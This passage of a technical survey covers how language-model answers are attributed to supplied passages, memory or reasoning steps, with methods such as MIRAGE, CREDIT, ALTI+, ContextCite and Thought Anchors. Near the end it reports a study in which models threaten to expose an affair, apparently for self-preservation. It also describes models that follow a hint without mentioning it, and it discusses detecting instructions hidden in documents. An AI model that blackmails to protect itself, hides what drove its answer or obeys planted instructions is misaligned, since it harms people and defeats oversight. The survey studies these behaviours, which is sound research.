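MIRAGE computes both probabilities with the passages present, and ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to the embedding of token j. It takes the highest-scoring passage tokens, for example the top 5 per cent, and cites the documents that contain them. If the model would write "1970" without the passages but writes "1968" with them, MIRAGE identifies the passage words that favour 1968 over 1970. If the model already gives 1968 nearly all the probability without the passages, they barely change the distribution, and MIRAGE gives the date no citation.

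Qi and colleagues evaluated MIRAGE on 1,144 examples in five languages, where people had judged whether each document supported the answer. MIRAGE agreed with those judgements 83 per cent of the time using the top 5 per cent of tokens, and 87 per cent after the researchers tuned a threshold on 142 labelled examples. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters agreed 84 per cent of the time when they first translated everything into English, and 68 per cent without translation.

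MIRAGE was also tested on long answers to questions from a Reddit forum. These answers had no human labels, and the entailment model judged the citations. For one of the two language models, MIRAGE's citations scored 45.6 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall from 0 to 100, compared with 30.6 for the citations the model wrote itself. For the other, the scores were 27.6 and 26.0.

These evaluations measure whether the citations are correct, but MIRAGE is meant to make them faithful. If a model answers from memory and a passage happens to agree, MIRAGE should cite nothing, but both evaluations would count the missing citation as an error. The results for long answers also depend on an entailment model, and the audit by Ding and colleagues shows that such models can do no better than guessing on some long answers.

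One example does suggest an advantage. An answer said that entering a code prevents false alarms, but the passage said only that the code stops the siren afterwards. The language model cited the passage and the entailment model accepted the citation, but MIRAGE cited nothing. To find out whether the language model had used the passage in its answer, the researchers would have had to change the passage and run the model again.

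### Replacing a value in the passages

Abbas and colleagues replaced dates and other numbers in the passages with false ones, as in the example of George Harrison's album. They labeled a claim "contextual" if the model gave the false number, and "parametric" if it gave the original number from memory. They excluded cases where the number also appeared in the question, because the model could have read it there.

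Six models received 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset whose questions call for longer answers, with five passages per question. The table gives the share of labelled claims that came from the models' memory.

| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
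| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire. The model wrote 1037 but still cited two of those passages. This was typical of the four larger models, which cited a source for 89 to 100 per cent of their claims from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages.

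#### What the rates depend on

The rates depend on how far the replacement date is from the original. Most of the replacement dates in the table were 18 to 40 years off. With a shift of only 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5 per cent for the 14-billion one. With a shift of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3 and 17.6 per cent. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, and the same model might have relied on the passage if the date had been plausible. Abbas and colleagues accept that the test measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and that the smallest shift comes closest to measuring where a claim came from.

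The rate also varied with the number of worked examples in the prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 5.4 per cent with none and 12.6 per cent with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

An earlier version of the experiment gave higher rates because it edited the passages but not their titles. A passage might state that the Olympics took place in 2029 under the title "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test would have counted the answer as memory. The researchers found the problem when people labelled 97 cases without seeing the automatic labels. Their labels differed from the automatic ones in 18 cases, 15 of them for this reason. Editing the titles, and excluding questions that contained the number, lowered the rate from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3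 to 15.7 per cent for Llama.

Depending on the model, 19 to 24 per cent of cases are undetermined because the new answer contains neither number. This makes the share of claims that came from memory very uncertain. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, that share would be between 6 and 7 per cent if all the undetermined claims came from the passages, and between 26 and 30 per cent if they all came from memory.

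In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false number alongside the one from its memory and flagged the source as apparently wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3 to 20.0 per cent. Human annotators disagreed with this choice. In a later check, a majority rejected 20 labels, 15 of which were for answers that followed the passage but included an objection to it.

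### Detecting answers from memory

Replacing a value requires the model to write a new answer, so a cheaper signal would be useful. Abbas and colleagues scored the same claims with ten existing or new methods and measured how well each separated claims from memory from claims from the passages. These are the averages over the six models for the main kinds of method:

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
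|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions for the disputed number when all the passages are removed | 0.79 |
| The same contrast, averaged over the sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Change in the claim's probability when only some passages are removed | 0.59–0.67 |
| Support, according to an entailment model | 0.51 |

The best method compares how spread out the model's predictions are with and without the passages. If the predictions are much less spread out with the passages, the passages probably supplied the number. If there was already little spread without them, the model may have answered from memory.

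#### Why the entailment check failed

Abbas and colleagues attribute the failure of the entailment check to post-rationalisation. A model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check finds support. This is a good argument about ordinary passages, but it can't explain their result. They had removed the original number from every passage, and for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the passages cited for the 35 claims from memory contained the number. A competent checker should have found a contradiction in nearly all of these claims, but the one they used rated them as slightly better supported than the claims from the passages.

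The experiment therefore shows that the entailment models missed contradictory numbers, which is a different weakness. With an unedited passage, even a perfect entailment model could not tell the two kinds of claim apart, because the passage would support both.

#### Why deletion methods did poorly

ContextCite, which fits a formula to the effects of random deletions, did no better than guessing on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with an AUROC of 0.507 (interval 0.413 to 0.605). Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims, and the best method scored 0.779.

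Suppose a model partly remembers two dates, each of which also appears in a passage. It gives each date a probability of 0.95 with its passage and 0.70 without it, so deleting the passage lowers the log-probability by about 0.31 in both cases. But if someone edits the passages to state false dates, the model might give the false date in one case and the original in the other. Deletion shows how much a passage adds to the model's confidence, but not which date the model would give if the passage contradicted what it remembers.

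That can't be the whole explanation, because the best method also deletes text. It removes all the passages and measures the effect on the disputed number alone. Even using the simple fall in that number's log-probability as the score gave an average AUROC of about 0.77. The passage-level methods measured the probability of the whole claim, where the number may be one token in a dozen. ContextCite might have done better if the researchers had applied it to the number alone.

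#### Knowledge is not use

The best method is also limited in a more basic way, because it mainly detects whether the model already knew the number. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the number without any passages for 220 of the claims. By the replacement test, only 29 of its answers on these claims (13 per cent) came from memory, and in the other 191 it followed the edited passage. For the 205 claims where it could not produce the number alone, 6 answers (3 per cent) came from memory. Knowing the number makes an answer from memory more likely, but the model usually follows the passage anyway. Within the 220 claims whose number the model already knew, the method's AUROC fell to 0.651.

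Measurements taken only with the passages present did no better than guessing on five of the six models. Once the input includes a supporting passage, the model's confidence is about the same whether or not it could have produced the number without the passage.

In practice, a detector would also have to find the suspicious number without being given its location. When Abbas and colleagues had the detector scan every number in an answer, AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

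### When a warning is worth showing

A detector could add a warning to claims that probably came from memory. Let c be the cost of missing such a claim, relative to the cost of a false warning, and let p be the precision, meaning the share of warnings that are right. A correct warning saves c and a false one costs 1, so the average gain per warning is

pc − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

Warnings are therefore worthwhile only if p > 1/(1 + c). More than half of them must be right if the two errors are equally bad (c = 1), and more than a quarter if a missed claim is three times as bad as a false warning (c = 3).

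The highest precision that Abbas and colleagues found was 0.45, on the largest Qwen model. At that precision, 45 of every 100 warnings would be right and 55 wrong. With c = 1, the result is a net loss of 10 (45 − 55). With c = 3, it is a net gain of 80 (3 × 45 − 55).

They conclude that the detector is not accurate enough to use, which is right if both kinds of error are equally bad. They also note that a missed claim is worse, because it misleads the reader about the evidence, while a false warning only makes the reader check a sound citation. With c = 3, warnings reduced the weighted total of errors by 32 per cent on the largest Qwen model, but by 7 per cent or less on each of the others. A detector that had to find the suspicious number first would probably do worse.

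A system could also put a warning on every citation, which is a useful control when c is high. About a fifth of the claims scored for the largest Qwen model came from memory, so warning about every claim would reduce the total cost once c exceeds 4. At c = 5, the reduction would be about 20 per cent. The detector did better, reducing the total cost by 46 per cent while flagging only 35 per cent of the claims.

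### Training a model to report what it relied on

A model could instead tell the reader whether its answer depended on what it was given. Zhou and colleagues ask models to end each response with a line that names the information they relied on, or states "none". Their training method, CREDIT, corrects that line:

1. The model answers a question that comes with a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage.
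2. The researchers remove the information and sample four more answers.
3. They compare the answers, label the information as influential or non-influential by the rule given earlier, and discard the unclear cases.
4. They rewrite the final line to fit the label, keep the rest of the response, and train the model on the result.

The reported score is balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model credits influential information and how often it correctly does not credit non-influential information. Guessing gives 0.50, as does always or never crediting the information. For example, GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent of influential user suggestions but also 65 per cent of non-influential ones, so its balanced accuracy was (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53.

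Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 with user suggestions. Nine of them credited an influential suggestion in at most 31 per cent of cases. After training, four smaller open models scored 0.85 to 0.90, but on a smaller, different set of questions. The table shows three of these four models' scores on both sets, before and after training.

| Model | Small test set | Set used for the frontier models | Answers in that set that agree with the suggestion |
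|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.69 → 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.55 → 0.69 |

These three therefore scored 0.79 to 0.81 on the same questions as the frontier models, still well above the best frontier score of 0.66.

#### Controls for the training

The gain depended on correct labels. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the shuffled statements described earlier, it scored 0.50 on the test set, so learning the format was not enough. The untrained model scored 0.51 when told to name only information that changed its answer. When another version of the training put the acknowledgement in the model's reasoning, the model scored 0.74 there but 0.50 in the final line, which is the part the user sees.

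A much simpler rule, which credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, did almost as well as CREDIT overall, scoring 0.76 to 0.89. The rule works because a model rarely gives a particular wrong answer unless someone suggested it. But a user can already see whether the answer matches their suggestion. Among matching answers, the rule is no better than guessing, because it credits the suggestion every time.

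The last column of the table is therefore the most important. CREDIT scores 0.69 to 0.75 there, so users do learn something from the trained models that they would not learn from the match. The models still make many errors, and most of their false credits probably come from confusing agreement with dependence. In 48 of the 50 that the researchers examined, the model would have given the same answer without the information.

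#### From suggestions to passages

Most of these results concern user suggestions, but a system that cites sources needs the method to work for retrieved passages. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on long passages that were written to argue for a wrong answer and were not part of its training. Training raised its balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 across three runs. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score below that of the untrained model. With two conflicting pieces of information in the prompt, CREDIT reached only 0.75 to 0.79.

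CREDIT's labels also measure something different from the replacement test. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the numbers by itself. For most of these, a removal test like CREDIT's would probably label the passages non-influential, because the model would give the same answer without them. The replacement test attributed 191 of the 220 to the passages, because the model adopted the false number. The replacement test is therefore more useful to an editor who plans to correct the passage, while a reader looking for independent evidence would be better off with the removal test.

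## Detecting hallucinations and pruning context

If the supplied text had little influence on an answer, the model may have made the answer up. Researchers first tested this warning sign on machine translation, where it is most likely to work because a model can hardly translate correctly without using the source sentence. But a model that answers questions can ignore its documents and still be right. Developers also use influence scores to shorten the input by keeping only the highest-scoring passages and asking the question again.

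### How much of a translation comes from the original

The translation models in these studies have an encoder, which reads the original sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. The decoder bases each token on both the original and the translation so far. If it relies too much on the translation so far, it can continue fluently with something unrelated to the original. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about the view from a window that was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful".

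ALTI+, a method from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, estimates how much of each translated token comes from the original. It relies on the fact that the output of an attention step is a sum of vectors, one for each input token, plus a constant. The closer a token's vector is to the whole output, the larger its share:

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖ − ‖yᵢ − tᵢⱼ‖) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖ − ‖yᵢ − tᵢₖ‖)

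Here yᵢ is the output at position i, tᵢⱼ is the vector that token j adds to it, and ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the output is (3, 1), and two tokens add (2, 1) and (1, 0). The output has size 4, and the two vectors lie at distances 1 and 3 from it. Subtracting each distance from the output's size gives 3 and 1, so the tokens get shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

ALTI+ then combines the shares across layers. Suppose each of two decoder layers takes 60 per cent directly from the original and 40 per cent from the translation so far. The upper layer's 40 per cent comes through the lower layer, which took 60 per cent from the original, so the original's total share is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. A hallucination detector averages this total over the translation's tokens and treats a low average as a warning.

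The calculation stops before the final step that turns the decoder's output into word probabilities, so it does not explain why the model chose one word over another. It also involves no ablation, so although a large share means that much of the information in the decoder came from the original, it does not show that changing the original would change the translation.

Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations by adding an unknown-word token to the translation so far. They counted a new translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score fell from at least 20 to 3 or less. The source sentence had little influence on these hallucinations. But the source's share of the influence was also lower in ordinary translations from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. A threshold that suits one language pair could therefore cause constant false alarms for another.

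### Tests on hallucinated translations

Dale and colleagues tested ALTI+ on naturally occurring hallucinations. They used 3,415 German-to-English translations, which earlier researchers had picked from 1.8 million because at least one of ten methods flagged a possible problem. Professional annotators judged 323 to be hallucinations and another 1,044 to contain less severe errors. A "fully detached" hallucination has no support in the source text.

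The main baseline was the model's own log-probability for its translation, averaged over the tokens. The experimenters also tried four external models, including COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality, and LaBSE, which measures how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are. The table gives the AUROC for ALTI+, log-probability, COMET-QE and LaBSE, and the precision of each when the threshold is low enough to catch 90 per cent of the hallucinations.

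| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision | AUROC, fully detached | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share from the original (ALTI+) | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |

ALTI+ was excellent at finding fully detached hallucinations, with more than twice the precision of log-probability. It was little use for finding hallucinations in general at the threshold needed to catch 90 per cent of them. Its precision was 12.5 per cent, while flagging every translation would have given 9.5 per cent, the share of hallucinations in the set. ALTI+ had to flag about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, compared with about 1,100 for LaBSE. The researchers suggest that averaging is the cause, because a few invented words barely lower the average for a long sentence.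 Precision would be even lower in ordinary use, where hallucinations are much rarer than in this set.

Dale and colleagues also used the scores to repair translations. They generated ten alternatives for each sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network, and chose the one with the largest share attributed to the source sentence. On 200 sentences, annotators found that this reduced the rate of hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, about as much as choosing with COMET-QE. Choosing with LaBSE did slightly better. However, 55 per cent of the first translations were hallucinations, so almost any new translation might have been an improvement. Picking one of the ten at random would show how much of the gain came from the scores.

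#### Concentrated and unchanging influence

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, found that the source sentence's share of the contributions to a translation isn't always low in a hallucination. They provoked hallucinations by misspelling or capitalising words in the source sentence, or by inserting an extra word. They then measured contributions with layerwise relevance propagation, which passes a fixed total of relevance back through the network. The source sentence's share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in normal translations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

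When the model hallucinated, it relied on a few tokens, mostly near the beginning of the source text, and kept relying on the same ones as it wrote. In a normal translation, the influential tokens change as the model works through the sentence. Xu and colleagues measured this by comparing the tokens' contributions at neighbouring stages of the translation. A score close to 1 meant the contributions hardly changed.

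These results may differ from those of Ferrando and colleagues because the teams induced hallucinations differently. Corrupting the partial translation could make the model continue from it with little use of the source text, whereas corrupting the source text could make the model rely heavily on a few of its tokens.

Xu and colleagues trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on the provoked hallucinations, then tested it on 831 translations that annotators had labelled, none of them provoked. Its AUROC was 0.91 for German to English and 0.97 for English to Chinese. Using attention weights instead lowered these scores to 0.70 and 0.69. Removing the measure of change over time lowered them to 0.77 and 0.80, while removing the contributions of individual tokens made almost no difference. The classifier never used the original text's total share of influence, so its success is not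 evidence that low influence indicates a hallucination.

The model's own probability was a strong signal in the earlier German–English study, but here it was worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.38 for German to English. The model's probability was low for faithful translations that contained rare words and high for hallucinations made of common ones. Many of the sentences came from European Union legislation, which may have contained more rare words than the earlier set.

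The researchers also ran the classifier on 10,000 news sentences, where hallucinations should be rare. Nine of the 20 translations it flagged most confidently were hallucinations. They then added a second detector based on sentence similarity, made both detectors much stricter, and counted only the translations that both flagged. There were only nine, but eight were hallucinations. For a system that sends suspicious translations to a person, this precision may be more useful than a high AUROC on a balanced test set.

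#### More languages, and an unfair test

In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison for 18 translation directions, including translations between English and Yoruba, Kashmiri or Manipuri. They measured how often each detector ranked the worse of two translations first, which equals AUROC when there are only two grades. They also tested translations from a version of the model that they had altered to hallucinate more.

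| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Hallucinations from the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Share from the original (ALTI+) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Unusual attention pattern | 0.53 | 0.61 |

On natural hallucinations, ALTI+ did worse than the model's own log-probability, which takes no extra computation. ALTI+ came first only with the altered model, in which the experimenters had multiplied by 0.3 the output of every attention layer that connects the decoder to the source text. It came first there because this change directly weakens the source text's contribution, which is what ALTI+ measures. Deletion methods have a similar advantage on deletion tests.

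The attention-based detector had looked promising in earlier work on German and English but performed close to chance here. In this model, about three quarters of the attention to the original went to the end-of-sentence marker, which carries almost no content. Ferrando and colleagues had found that decoders attend more to this marker when they are relying on the translation so far, so heavy attention to the original can indicate that the model is not using it. Ignoring the marker helped only slightly, and the best version of the detector still scored 0.55.

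Dale and colleagues found contributions more useful for detecting omissions. They reversed the calculation to measure how much the model used each token of the original, since an unused token may be missing from the translation. This version scored 0.77, compared with 0.56 for log-probability. Contributions also beat log-probability at finding individual hallucinated words, and combining the two worked even better. The test for omissions wouldn't transfer to retrieved documents, because most of what a search returns is irrelevant to the question and a good answer leaves it out.

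### Why low influence says less about answers

In translation, a correct output with little influence from the input is rare. In question answering it is common, because the model may know the answer. Influence and correctness can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High influence | The model read an accurate passage correctly | The model misread a passage or copied a false one |
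| Low influence | The model remembered the answer, or several passages repeated it | The model invented the answer or remembered something false |

A warning for low influence catches only the errors in the bottom row, and it also flags every correct answer there. How well it works depends on how many answers fall into each group. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers:

| | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
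|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 560 | 60 | 10% |
| Low influence | 280 | 100 | 26% |

The warning is useful here, since answers with low influence are more than twice as likely to be wrong. Suppose a new version of the model makes the same 160 errors, but half of the 560 correct answers that depended on the documents no longer do, because the model has learned those facts. The low-influence group now contains 560 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, an error rate of 15 per cent. The high-influence group contains 280 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, an error rate of 18 per cent. The warning now flags the group with the lower error rate, and its AUROC has fallen from 0.65 to 0.48, even though the model is no less accurate.

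A passage's influence on an answer does not show that the answer is correct. Abbas and colleagues put false dates in their passages, so answers that followed the passages were wrong, while answers from memory gave the original date. A perfect detector of low influence would have flagged the original dates and accepted the false ones.

This matters less if every answer must come from the supplied documents, as a company's help desk might require. Low influence then suggests that an answer breaks this rule, whether or not the answer is true. But leave-one-out still gives false alarms when the documents repeat a fact.

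Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Chuang and colleagues that some attention heads are more useful than others for detecting hallucinations. This fits the poor results for averaged attention in translation. Choosing the right heads would improve the measurement of influence, but influence alone cannot show whether a claim the model has memorized is true.

### Checking what the influential sentences say

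A detector can get around part of this problem by looking at what the influential sentences say, as well as how influential they are. This is how Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to verify answers:

1. Llama-3-8B answers a question from the full context, in a word or short phrase.
2. ContextCite scores every sentence of the context for its influence on the answer, using 256 runs of the model.
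3. The model combines the question and its answer into one statement.
4. The model reads only the k highest-scoring sentences and states whether they show that the statement is correct. Its probability of answering "yes" is the verification score.

This procedure can catch an answer based on a misread passage, which a warning for low influence would miss. Suppose the context states that *Wonderwall Music*, George Harrison's first solo album, came out in 1968, and that *All Things Must Pass*, his first album after the Beatles split up, came out in 1970. Asked when his first solo album came out, the model answers 1970. ContextCite should return the sentence about *All Things Must Pass*. Given only that sentence, the model may detect that it doesn't describe the album as his first solo album.

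The experimenters tried this on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. On both, the verification score separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than it did when the model checked its answer against the full context. Part of the gain could come from the shorter text, because language models often miss relevant facts in long inputs. A control that gave the model the same number of sentences, chosen by a search engine or at random, would help separate the effect of the scores from the effect of length.

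The test also contained few of the cases where the method is likely to fail. The Natural Questions sample included only questions that the accompanying article could answer. If the context doesn't contain the answer but the model answers correctly from its training, the top sentences will not support the answer and the method will wrongly flag it as a hallucination. In the Harrison example, the shortened text also leaves out the sentence about *Wonderwall Music*, so if the model misses the distinction between the albums again, nothing in the text will contradict its answer.

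#### When high influence is the warning

Instructions hidden in a document to control the model's answer should produce the opposite signal, because a successful attack should give the hidden text a high score. As mentioned earlier, ContextCite ranked such text first more than 95 per cent of the time, but this result comes partly from small samples. One contained 20 handwritten attacks, and another contained the 22 attacks that worked out of 1,000 attempts to find an effective string of characters automatically.

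In one failure, a hidden instruction directed the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a Japanese player. The answer drew mostly on the genuine article and included one false reference to 10-ball. The instruction ranked among the top three sources but not first. Scoring only the false statement, instead of the whole answer, would probably have made the instruction stand out more, but the user would already have to suspect that statement. An attack and the passage that properly answers the question can both score high, so a person still has to read the flagged text.

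### Asking again with less text

For pruning, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the same scores to select the top k sources, then had the model answer the question again using only those. They measured word-overlap F1 between each answer and the reference answer. On the same two samples of 1,000 questions, Llama-3-8B had a higher average F1 with the selected sources than with the full context. They kept the top 2 to 16 sentences for HotpotQA and the top 8 to 128 for Natural Questions.

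The inputs were less uniform than these numbers suggest. For HotpotQA, the experimenters kept the whole of any document that contained a top sentence, so selecting 16 sentences could retain much of the original context. Natural Questions articles averaged 103 sentences, so keeping the top 128 leaves an average-length article uncut.

#### The first answer chooses the evidence

The main risk is that the scores measure influence on the model's first answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the model in the Harrison example gives these probabilities:

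| Sentences in the context | Probability of "1968" | Probability of "1970" |
|---|---|---|
| Both albums | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| *Wonderwall Music* only | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| *All Things Must Pass* only | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The model first answers 1970. For that answer, the leave-one-out score of the sentence about *All Things Must Pass* is ln(0.55 / 0.05), or 2.40. The sentence about *Wonderwall Music* gets ln(0.55 / 0.90), or −0.49, because it makes 1970 less likely. A system that keeps only the top sentence therefore discards the correct evidence, and the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.55 to 0.90. The scores are perfectly faithful, but they measure how much each sentence supports the model's answer, not whether that answer is correct. Scoring the sentences for the answer 1968 would have reversed the ranking, with 2.08 for *Wonderwall Music* and −0.75 for *All Things Must Pass*.

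The prompt in these experiments also included an instruction to say so if the model could not find the answer. When the model refused to answer for this reason, the scores showed which sentences led to the refusal. These are not necessarily the sentences that contain the answer.

Pruning can't improve a fully correct answer, so any gain must come from answers that were wrong or only partly right. The scores for these answers are the most likely to favour the wrong evidence. The gains in average F1 show that pruning helped these answers more than it harmed the others. This may be because a wrong answer often comes from the right passage, for instance when the model picks the wrong date from a paragraph that also contains the right one. Keeping the whole passage would preserve the right date, while keeping single sentences might not.

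A developer should count how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, because an average doesn't show how often each occurs. The negative scores may also be useful. A source with a large negative score contradicts the first answer, so a system could keep it along with the top-scoring sources and let the model compare them. The system could also sample several first answers and keep the best sources for each.

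#### What the gains were compared with

Cohen-Wang and colleagues later repeated the pruning experiment with AT2, which predicts the effects of ablation from attention weights. They used 4,000 HotpotQA questions and kept or removed whole passages. Each question needs information from two passages, and most of the others are distractors. Pruning with AT2 gave a higher average F1 than using the full context. With the same number of passages kept, it also gave a higher average F1 than pruning by average attention or by a formula fitted to 32 ablations for each question.

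| Experiment | Main comparisons | Remaining explanations for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, verification | Full context | Shorter text; relevance to the question; extra computation |
| ContextCite, pruning | Full context | Shorter text; relevance to the question; extra computation |
| AT2, pruning | Full context; the two labelled passages; two other attribution methods with equally many passages | Relevance to the question |

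The AT2 comparison is stronger because the attribution methods kept the same number of passages, so a shorter input can't explain why AT2 did better than average attention. Extra computation can't explain much of the gain either, since scoring takes less than half the time of one forward pass, although the model also has to write a second answer. ContextCite uses 256 runs for each question, so a control given the same amount of computation would be much harder to beat.

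Both lack a comparison with a ranking that doesn't measure the model at all, such as a search engine's. Both datasets contain a lot of text unrelated to the question, and a search engine might remove it just as well. It would also rank passages by the question instead of the model's first answer, so a wrong first answer could not affect the ranking. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already used a similar method, the similarity of sentence embeddings, as a baseline when they tested how well ContextCite finds influential sentences.

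On HotpotQA, the two labelled passages gave a much higher F1 than the full context, so a better ranking could measurably improve F1. If a search engine came as close to that F1 as AT2 does, developers could prune the context before the first answer and would not need influence scores for this task.

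## Tracing reasoning steps and agent actions

In the examples so far, a model has read some passages and written a short answer. A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences before it answers. An agent, a model that acts by calling tools such as a booking system, may take dozens of steps. Much of the influence in these longer transcripts is indirect, because an early sentence affects a later one, which then affects the answer.

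### A score of zero for the step that mattered

Suppose a model works out an expense claim in three steps:

1. "The invoice is in euros."
2. "At 1.10 dollars to the euro, 500 euros comes to 550 dollars."
3. "Claim $550."

The model writes the conversion 90 per cent of the time with step 1 and 20 per cent without it, when it usually treats the amount as dollars. It produces the $550 claim with probability 0.98 after a conversion and 0.01 otherwise.

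Rescoring removes step 1 but keeps step 2. The probability of "$550" stays at 0.98, so step 1 scores 0. Regeneration lets the model rewrite step 2. The probability of claiming $550 is now 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.883 with step 1 and 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.204 without it, so step 1 scores ln(0.883 / 0.204) = 1.47. The rescoring score is step 1's direct effect on the claim, and the regeneration score is its total effect.

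One can also score each link between steps separately and follow the links backwards. Removing step 1 lowers the log-probability of step 2 by ln(0.9 / 0.2), or 1.50, and step 3 clearly depends on step 2. But both links can be strong even if step 1 has no effect on the claim. This would happen if step 2 took only the invoice number from step 1, and step 3 took only the amount from step 2.

Recent methods use both approaches. *DeltaTrace* (2026) masks source tokens and rescores the same response, keeping all the response's earlier tokens in place. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that also take images as input, sums contributions over all paths from a token to the answer, including paths through the reasoning.

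### Which reasoning sentences matter

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to explain a model's final response using sources that include its written thoughts, which they call thought attribution. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 400 questions about passages and 400 about opinions on global issues. As with passages, AT2 did about as well as formulas fitted to each example, and better than average attention or gradients.

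These ablations hide some of the thoughts and rescore the same response, without having the model generate new thoughts. An early thought can get some credit when an ablation also hides the later thoughts that repeat it, but it gets none for leading the model to those later thoughts.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured total effects by regeneration:

1. Cut the reasoning just before a sentence S, and let the model continue from there 100 times.
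2. Keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from S.
3. Compare their final answers with those of 100 continuations that start just after S.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers, so it measures how far S moved the answers but not whether it improved them. The experimenters studied 20 reasoning traces, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so scoring every sentence of one trace takes about 14,000 continuations.

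An older method, which takes less compute, interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations mattered most by that measure, while resampling gave the highest scores to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Resampling shows the chance of the right answer, 19, rising sharply at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer misses the change, presumably because the model had not yet done the conversion.

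Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct effects by blocking all attention to one sentence and recording how the predictions for each later sentence changed. These effects correlated with the resampling effects at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. They regard this as substantial agreement between two noisy measures of different things, but it is much too weak for direct effects to substitute for total ones.

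#### Ideas that come back

A model may also restate a deleted idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted how many attempts that took. In their test scenario, models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" took one to four attempts in all four models and barely changed how often they chose blackmail, even though such statements look like the motive. Sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect.

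The result for plans is partly a product of the measure, which keeps only continuations in which nothing like the deleted sentence reappears. A continuation that never mentions sending a threat is unlikely to end with one. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because a continuation could easily end in blackmail without stating that motive.

The same researchers compared two ways of changing a trace. Inserting sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had almost no effect on the final decision, while inserting sentences that the model itself produced at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. An edit may therefore have no effect only because the model ignored an unnatural sentence.

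Another of their experiments shows indirect influence. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and picked 40 traces in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model finish. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. A test that deleted the hint but kept all the reasoning fixed would have missed most of this effect.

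### Measuring whether the answer goes through the reasoning

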